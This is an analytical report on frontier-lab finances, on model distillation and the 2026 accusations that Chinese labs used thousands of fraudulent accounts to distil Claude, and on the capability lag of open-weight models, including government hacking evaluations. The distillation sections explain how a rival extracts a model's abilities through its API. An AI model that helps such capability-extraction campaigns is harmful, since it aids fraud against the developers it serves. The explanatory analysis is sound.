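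OpenAI's recent revenue growth has come mainly from businesses. Its president, Greg Brockman, says that business sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of the total. If they rose from $2.5 billion to roughly $5 billion, they supplied about three-quarters of the quarter's growth. Advertising in ChatGPT, which began in February, is small by comparison. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI expected it to bring in $1 billion a year.

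Landymore also describes an episode that shows why reported losses are better evidence than run-rate revenue. In October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, after telling investors a month earlier that it was $70 billion. Four times its actual third-quarter revenue would be $40 billion. A fast-growing company can honestly report a run-rate above its recent sales, but $70 billion was far above OpenAI's.

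Google and Meta publish audited accounts, but neither reports a separate profit or loss for its models. Google uses Gemini, its family of models, in its search engine, office software and cloud services, and outsiders can't tell how much of its advertising revenue comes from Gemini. Google also profits from a rival's spending, since Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, according to Rijo. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and can benefit from better models without selling access to them. Either company could be making money on AI now, or could lose money on it for years, without outsiders being able to tell.

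### The $895 billion still to pay

The income figures above exclude Anthropic's $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, because a company records an expense when it uses a service, not when it promises to buy it. EconoTimes reports that about $447.5 billion is due through 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. The $447.5 billion probably includes the $69.8 billion, in which case the payments fall due as follows.

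| Period | Due ($bn) | Average per year ($bn) | Yearly sales needed at $2.08 per dollar of compute ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70 | 70 | 145 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 378 | 116 | 242 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 448 | 30 | 62 |

The last column shows the sales that would keep Anthropic's compute efficiency at its level in the second quarter of 2026, when the company made a small operating profit. This is a rough guide to the growth Anthropic needs. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, which would just about cover the first year's commitments and leave nothing for salaries or other expenses.

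Anthropic's sales would have to grow by about a third every quarter to reach $145 billion in the first year, which is slower than the 47% growth in the third quarter. To average $242 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, they would have to grow by just under 60% a year from now until the middle of that period. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) similarly concludes that annual revenue must rise to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic might manage with less if salaries and other costs grew more slowly than sales. If it needed only $1.50 of sales per dollar of compute, it would have to average $174 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030.

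The figure for the years after 2030 is probably low because Anthropic has not yet signed all its contracts for that period, not because it expects to need fewer computers. The $895 billion excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed amount.

It is less clear how much of the money Anthropic must pay no matter what happens. About $213.8 billion is in agreements that it can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. The remaining $682 billion or so is in agreements without such terms. Using the October prospectus, Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that 70% of their value, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable. Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the computers.

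Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. At the end of June they had signed up for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, according to Kahn, and many can cut their use or leave at short notice. The company has been offering discounts to businesses that agree to spend a minimum amount over several years.

If Anthropic's sales stayed flat at $68 billion a year, it would be about $22 billion short in the first year and about $68 billion short in each year after that. This counts expenses other than compute at $20 billion a year, based on about $5 billion in the second quarter. At the end of September, Anthropic could draw on $146.6 billion, including a credit line, which would last until about the middle of 2029. The planned share sale, which Tully expects to raise around $100 billion, would extend that to about the end of 2030. These estimates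 assume that Anthropic cancels nothing and that its current customers keep paying as much as they do now.

Future sales can't be predicted from the accounts. Williams says that either growth continues, in which case Anthropic can easily afford its commitments, or demand for its coding tools and other products is close to its limit. Mowshowitz blames the slower third quarter on models that users disliked and strong competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up again. Anthropic tells investors, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time." At $17 billion a quarter, growth can slow a lot and still be fast enough to cover the commitments, provided that the price of a token does not fall much faster than the cost of producing it.

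## How does distillation work, and how much of a model's ability does it pass on?

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, so the student's developer skips some of the work that went into the teacher. It is one way to build a close substitute for a frontier model cheaply, and token prices will probably fall faster if rivals can do so. Google researchers devised the best-known version to shrink their own models, whose inner workings they could see. A rival sees only the teacher's text output, and researchers disagree about how much ability a student can gain from it.

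### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

An image classifier scores every possible label, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the probabilities of the wrong labels are informative too. A classifier may give a photo of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. A human label of "BMW" doesn't show which mistakes are more reasonable.

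These probabilities are usually so small that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues enlarged them by dividing each score z by a number T, which they called the temperature:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

When T is 1, this is the ordinary softmax, and raising T brings the probabilities closer together. The table below uses invented numbers. The teacher gives the three labels scores of 10, 4 and 0, and the student starts with 6, 3 and 3.

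| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, T = 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| Teacher, T = 5 | 69.6% | 21.0% | 9.4% |
| Student, T = 5 | 47.7% | 26.2% | 26.2% |

The student already gives "BMW" the highest probability but gives "truck" and "carrot" equal probabilities. Training it to match the teacher changes each score in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the teacher's. The gap is 17 percentage points for "carrot" and 5 for "truck", so training lowers the "carrot" score about three times as much as the "truck" score. Training on the label "BMW" alone would lower both by the same amount.

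The method can use true labels as well, where they exist. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is then

loss = w × T² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − w) × (−log q_correct)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, and q_correct is the student's probability for the true label at temperature 1. The first term is smallest when the student matches the teacher exactly. Its effect on the scores shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T² as T rises, and the factor T² cancels this out. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving the true labels a small weight.

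"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single setting that made it too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probability of "3" that the large network gave to pictures of other digits.

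Similarly, a language model gives a probability to every token it could write next, so a lab that distils its own model gets tens of thousands of probabilities for each token of training text. Labs routinely do this to make the smaller, cheaper models they sell alongside their largest.

### What a rival can learn from text

Nathan Lambert, one of the developers of the open-weight Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the method of Hinton and colleagues does not work through an API, because the API does not return the probabilities it needs. A rival gets one piece of text, a single draw from the teacher's probabilities. If the picture classifier worked this way, a rival who asked about the BMW repeatedly would see "garbage truck" about once in 400 answers and "carrot" about once in 22,000. Someone with full access could read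 both numbers off a single answer. Text can therefore reveal the same information, but only through far more queries.

Distillation in its current sense is therefore ordinary training on text that another model wrote. The student usually starts as a pre-trained model and learns to predict the teacher's answers token by token, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning. The simplest training data is a set of questions with the teacher's final answers, which teach the student what a good answer looks like but little about how to reach one.

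Worked reasoning is more useful than answers alone. Current models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and a student that learns to predict those steps practises each of them. Records of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, also show the order of work: which file the teacher opened, which test it ran, and what it changed after the test failed.

The teacher can also grade the student's answers. The student writes its own answers, the teacher scores them against a checklist, and the scores guide the student's reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude this way. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, doubts that it helps much, because model graders are unreliable and grading every attempt with a model as expensive as Fable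 would cost too much.

### What hidden reasoning protects

Most frontier labs now hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary at most. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google so quickly stopped showing Gemini's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much the reasoning helps in copying a model. The student was a version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion weights, tested on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

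On GSM8K, the student scored 0.8% before training and 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone. Training on worked reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview raised its score to between 52% and 55%. The gains on MATH were much smaller, from 1% untrained to 11% with answers alone and between 12% and 16% with reasoning. Summaries also helped, but less than full reasoning.

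A score of 0.8% on school arithmetic is suspiciously low for a model of that size. The untrained student probably often failed to answer in the expected form, so some of the jump likely came from learning the form rather than the arithmetic. But the students trained on answers alone had the same chance to learn the form, and they stayed far behind on GSM8K.

A student that is already capable may gain nothing from distillation. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 68.4% on 500 competition problems before distillation and 67.8% after learning from a 14-billion-weight teacher of the same family. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the training data, its score dropped to 31.4%. Training on answers alone had taught the student to stop working problems out, so careless distillation can make a capable model worse.

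Hiding the reasoning may protect a lab less than these results suggest. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that students trained with the help of public summaries did about as well as students trained on the full reasoning, after both went through reinforcement learning. The students had at most 3 billion weights, and the teachers were not the companies' most capable models. The result still matters because a serious rival would add reinforcement learning.

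### Style, skills and knowledge

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) was the first careful test of copying from a commercial model. The team included all the researchers behind Koala, who had recently promoted such copying. Koala, a $100 Berkeley model, had helped convince Sernau that Google had no moat. The team trained models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Around 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better.

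On standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, however, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and training on more ChatGPT text did not help. They had learned ChatGPT's style. The share of their answers that used a list when ChatGPT's did rose from 13% to 81%, and the share written in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers could not easily tell a confident wrong answer from a confident right one. Koala's good ratings, which Sernau had relied on, came from the same kind of comparison by crowd workers.

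Gudibande and colleagues also tried copying one narrow skill, answering factual questions of the kind people type into a search engine. ChatGPT scored 31% on Natural Questions, a test of this skill.

| Student | Before copying | After about 90,000 varied ChatGPT conversations and replies | After 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| 13 billion weights | 20% | 15% | 27% |

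The broad data made the students worse at this test, while a much smaller set of similar questions closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger student and ChatGPT. Using a larger base model helped in every case. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company with a big lead in its underlying model was well placed to keep that lead. The limits they listed include using simple methods to collect data and not using the teacher as a grader.

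Reasoning turned out to be easier to copy than knowledge. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in 2025, it also released smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs, including the full reasoning. Epoch AI compares four of them, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on tests of competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
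|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA, where guessing scores about 25%. It can learn to work through equations, but it is too small to store many of the facts that GPQA requires. The distillation used only around 4 billion tokens. Conditions were close to ideal for copying a model, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use all of its reasoning.

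Later studies also found that the student's size limits how much it can learn from the teacher. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher worked by calling a model between 3 and 85 times for each problem. More calls improved the teacher's results, but a student with 1.7 billion weights did not clearly improve when trained on those better results. Longer training, cleaner data and adjusting more of its weights all failed to make it match the teacher. A student with 4 billion weights outperformed the teacher.

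A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) distilled teachers of increasing size into small students during pre-training and measured how well the students predicted unseen text. Beyond a certain point, a stronger teacher helped the student less than a weaker one did. With the largest teacher, a student of standard design improved by 2.57% over training without a teacher. A rival therefore can't count on gaining more by distilling Claude or GPT just because those models have improved.

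*Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) likewise found that the teacher's ability was not the main factor, and reported strong results in mathematics and coding from only 800 carefully chosen examples. So few examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the student must already have learned most of what it needed, and the examples probably helped it use what it had learned.

Copied skills also weaken on unfamiliar tasks. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) trained a student with 8 billion weights on the teacher's successful attempts and tested it on 44 tasks unlike those in its training. The teacher succeeded on 20, and the student on 9 in one trial and 11 in another, about half as many. The length of the reasoning in the training data also mattered a great deal. On a separate set of 18 hard tasks, the student's success rate was 6% when trained with no reasoning, 44% with reasoning cut off at 1,500 characters,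 and 17% with a 3,000-character cutoff. With only 18 tasks these percentages are rough, but a small student apparently reasons less well when its reasoning is as long as the teacher's.

All these students are far smaller than the models that worry Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer such as Moonshot starts from its own huge base model, so size and basic knowledge limit it less. But its model may be more like the student in *DistillGuard*, which already had most of the knowledge the teacher could pass on.

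### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of running large campaigns to distil Claude, and in June it accused Alibaba of a larger one, as reported in Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

| Accused | Allegation made | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for the three labs together |
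| Moonshot AI | February | over 3.4 million | as above |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | as above |
| Alibaba | June | 28.8 million | more than 25,000 |

The campaigns concentrated on what Claude did best, especially coding and using software tools. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If so, copying can start almost as soon as a model goes on sale, although the copier still has to train its own model on the outputs and test it.

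Other American labs made similar complaints. According to written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood, OpenAI sent a congressional committee a memo in February accusing DeepSeek and others. Lawfare reported that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven labs. CyberScoop reports that the operators linked to Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day at their peak. The activity alleged in June averaged around 640,000 exchanges a day over about six weeks.

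The US government has repeated the accusations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, billions of tokens have been taken since 2024. That could be enough for a modest experiment or a large share of a model's fine-tuning data. OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning examples, has about 10 billion tokens,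 according to RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*.

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in June or immediately to Reuters in September (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026; Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the White House claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and called distillation a common technique across the industry. Tian mostly defends the practice as legitimate and does not dispute the number of accounts or exchanges.

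Outsiders can't check those numbers, because Anthropic holds the records. The company says it attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence, partly from details of the requests, and that industry partners confirmed some of them. The figures probably reflect the traffic Anthropic found fairly well, but they leave out any use it didn't detect, so they can't establish the total. They also don't measure how much the student models learned.

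### What the lessons would cost at list prices

Lambert assumes that an exchange takes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which puts the February campaigns at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model; by comparison, fine-tuning Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens. Adding Alibaba's alleged exchanges raises the total to between about 450 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens.

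GPT-5.6 Sol's list prices, $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, can serve as a proxy for Claude's. At those prices, the tokens would cost between $2 million and $6 million if all were input, and between $14 million and $34 million if all were output. The true figure should lie between these extremes, probably nearer the lower one, because a model working on a task rereads the same documents and earlier steps many times.

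Even $34 million is about 0.35% of the $9.7 billion Anthropic spent on research and development in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic had missed nine exchanges for every one it found, the bill would still be under 4% of that spending. The 4 billion tokens it took to distil R1 would cost at most $120,000 at Sol's prices.

This price covers only the teaching material. The copier still has to pre-train a capable base model, build practice environments, run reinforcement learning and pay for failed experiments. Distillation mainly saves the copier some of the work of writing and checking good examples. Lambert adds that it lets labs short of chips use someone else's, which is an advantage for Chinese companies under American export controls.

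### How much of the catching up does distillation explain?

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of the accused labs depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The September advisory goes further and calls distillation the "critical core" of the six firms' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic and the US agencies have seen evidence that others haven't, but they also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic sells the product that it says others are copying, and it supports the export controls, which would look ineffective if Chinese labs had caught up on their own, as Anthropic argues in its own post. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its training material. US officials were already threatening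 sanctions when the advisory appeared.

Epoch AI, which does not sell models, gives a middle estimate. From patchy evidence, it guesses that distillation lets a lab get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but not ten times less. On GPQA, small models distilled from R1 matched models that had used several times more pre-training compute, and on MATH the gap was orders of magnitude. The difference between the two tests made the author wary of relying on either. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

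Training costs are growing 2.4 times a year, so a threefold saving could offset about 15 months of growth. This is a rough upper estimate, because frontier labs also distil their own models and can make part of the saving themselves.

Lambert accepts that Chinese labs distil American models but thinks the effect is modest and shrinking. Thompson had written that labs use the strongest models as teachers during reinforcement learning and that this is becoming more important. Lambert replied that the teacher's text matters mostly at an earlier stage, when it shows a model how to begin reasoning in a new area. A long process of filtering examples and practising follows, and most of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes into the student's own attempts, which a teacher cannot supply. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind Olmo 3 and OpenThoughts struggled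 to use the newest models as teachers and often got better results from a smaller one.

Lambert's interest is opposed to Anthropic's, because Olmo 3 relied on text generated by other models and broad restrictions on distillation could make such work harder. But others share much of his view. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by an AI researcher, calls frontier outputs an excellent way to start developing reasoning ability but says that Chinese labs would not slow down much without them. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions against labs that commit fraud but expects that ending distillation would only slow Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies.

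The Kimi K3 case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell how much a model gained from distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, and Kratsios said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable. Lambert thinks Fable 5 is unlikely to have been K3's teacher, because it came out only weeks before K3. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving Fable or its larger relative, Mythos. Moonshot could have been collecting Fable's outputs in July for a later model, in which case Kratsios and Lambert would both be partly right. Traces of American models in K3 would show that it had trained on their text, but not how much that text improved it.

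Part of the disagreement may come from averaging over very different skills. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to success, so a student that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Suppose it solves a new kind of task once in 10,000 attempts. If a few thousand examples from a teacher raise that to one in 20, each success takes 500 times fewer attempts, and the student can then improve without the teacher. In a field where the student already succeeds often, the same examples would add almost nothing. Lambert cites advanced physics, where American labs are far ahead, as an area where copying could help a lot.

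Western developers also learn from Chinese ones through distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at the start of fine-tuning its model Inkling, which Kimi's licence allows. A frontier lab can study an open-weight rival's methods and outputs, though it gains less when the rival is behind.

Distillation could be a minor cause of Chinese progress and still cost the labs a great deal. If training on the illustrative lab's answers let a cheap rival arrive one month earlier, the lab would lose $750 million. At list prices, the rival would have paid perhaps $34 million for those answers.

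## How far behind are open-weight models?

Frontier labs' lead over open-weight imitators is the capability lag, the time between the first closed model to reach a given level of ability and the first open-weight model to match it. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to about eight months, and two testers can reach very different figures for the same model.

### Counting the days

An open-weight model's lag is the number of days between its release and the release of the first closed model on public sale that scored at least as high on the same benchmark. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and combines the results. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

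The length of the lag depends on the end date used. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro through its own API on 23 October, so Anthropic's customers had an alternative after 52 days. Other companies could not host the model and undercut Moonshot until the weights came out. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models, and Raschka put it 93 days behind.

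### One model, two months behind or eight

The choice of benchmark matters even more. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. According to DeepSeek's published results, it was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

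The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, on some of CAISI's tests.

| Test | Task | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | school competition mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| FrontierScience | expert-level science problems | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported faults in public software | 74% | 79% |
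| PortBench | rewriting software tools in another programming language | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | computer-security challenges | 32% | 46% |

V4 Pro overtook Opus 4.6 on competition mathematics and FrontierScience in less than three months. It hadn't caught up on PortBench, where it scored 44%, close to the 41% of GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's small, cheap models.

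Every model in CAISI's comparison scored at least 90% on the mathematics tests, so those tests are now too easy to separate the models. DeepSeek also chose which results to publish, whereas CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any scores. CAISI belongs to a government that is trying to slow Chinese labs down, which is a reason for some caution. But CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's low results.

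### Months behind and points behind

The lag dates the moment when closed models stood where open-weight models stand now. It does not tell a customer how much better the best closed model is today. CAISI estimates that second quantity, the gap in ability, with a method from exam design. Each model i has an ability θ, each task j has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

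P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, released in the same month as V4 Pro, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

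The capability gap between open-weight and closed models is roughly the time lag multiplied by the speed at which closed models improve. Epoch AI measures the gap and the lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

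Closed models that gain eight points in six months are improving at 16 points a year. If they sped up to 32 points a year and the lag stayed at six months, the gap would double to 16 points. Anyone relying on open-weight models would be giving up twice as much, even though the lag had not changed.

A single launch can also leave open-weight models far behind in score but only a few months behind in time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on Artificial Analysis's main index on 17 June, the day after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The new model scored 51, which matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But it was nine points behind the frontier, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 that month with a score of 60.

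### The open-weight releases of 2026

Early in the year, a stronger closed model came out within days of each new open-weight model. In February, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released eight days later, scored 156.6. In April, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, three days after K2.6.

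Z.ai described GLM-5.2, its June model, as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release, but rated its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3 changed many people's minds about the gap in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on front-end coding (building the parts of software that users see) in tests by the evaluator Arena. According to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Fedasiuk concluded that China had caught up and dismissed the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months. The article itself put the remaining gap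 at a couple of weeks.

British and American government testers saw a much larger gap in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 also failed to gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models succeeded in about 20.

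K3.1 Pro followed three months later. It is K3 with further post-training, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no previous open-weight model had come so close to the frontier on that index. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. Ergo was then the strongest American open-weight model, about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

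| Model | Weights public | Lag at release | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | about 8 months | CAISI, five fields |
| GLM-5.2 | June | about 6 months | CAISI, four fields |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis main index |
| Kimi K3 | July | 95 days | Raschka, Artificial Analysis index for comparisons over time |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 64 days | Raschka, same index |
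| Ergo | December | 175 days | Raschka, same index |

The longest lags in the table come from CAISI and the shortest from Artificial Analysis's indexes, so the table does not show a steady fall from eight months to two. CAISI has published no overall estimate for either Kimi model. GLM-5.2 appears twice, so its two entries are a fairer guide to how much the method matters.

### Has the lag shrunk since 2023?

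The gap between open-weight and frontier models has not narrowed, by Epoch AI's measure. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and an average gap of 7 points between January 2023 and October 2025, both slightly smaller than in early 2026. The lag on the day an open-weight model is released has risen and fallen. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and also gives later figures for Kimi.

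Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the lag moves in cycles. They divide the history of language models into three eras, in which progress came first from making models bigger, then from reasoning, and then from agents. They tested the leading models of each era on the benchmarks of the time. In each era a frontier lab jumped ahead with a new method, and the others worked out how it was done. With each new era, open-weight models caught up with the first closed model in half the time it had taken in the era before. Three eras provide only two such comparisons, which is slim evidence for a general rule, but the cycle explains why the lag can look short just before a frontier lab finds something new.

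In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin, who founded a company that serves open-weight models, did not believe this forecast. The same calculation on 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no change over the whole period. On 3 December, the lag on Raschka's measure was 93 days.

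The lag has shrunk most clearly in hacking, though the latest estimate is less encouraging for open-weight developers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, puts V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index and put the newer GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind. The overall lag may also grow. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

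### Harder tests, longer lags

Open-weight models tend to lag further behind on tests that their developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that its own estimate of the lag is probably too short for this reason, and suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks.

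Private tests may also be harder. CAISI's two software tests allow a somewhat better comparison, since both measure programming. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which anyone can download, and by 16 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Tuning to the public test could explain the difference, but PortBench also requires writing whole programs, while SWE-bench Verified requires repairing existing code. Comparing a public test with a private one of similar difficulty would better separate the effect of tuning from that of difficulty.

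The gap was also wider in a long attack than on short tasks. On short hacking tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models from four months earlier. In the 32-step attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the long attack it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier of hacking even at release. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of the plan.

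Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found no such penalty in data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so with that lag they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. The doubling time for open-weight models is 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's example is a good reason not to rely on that.

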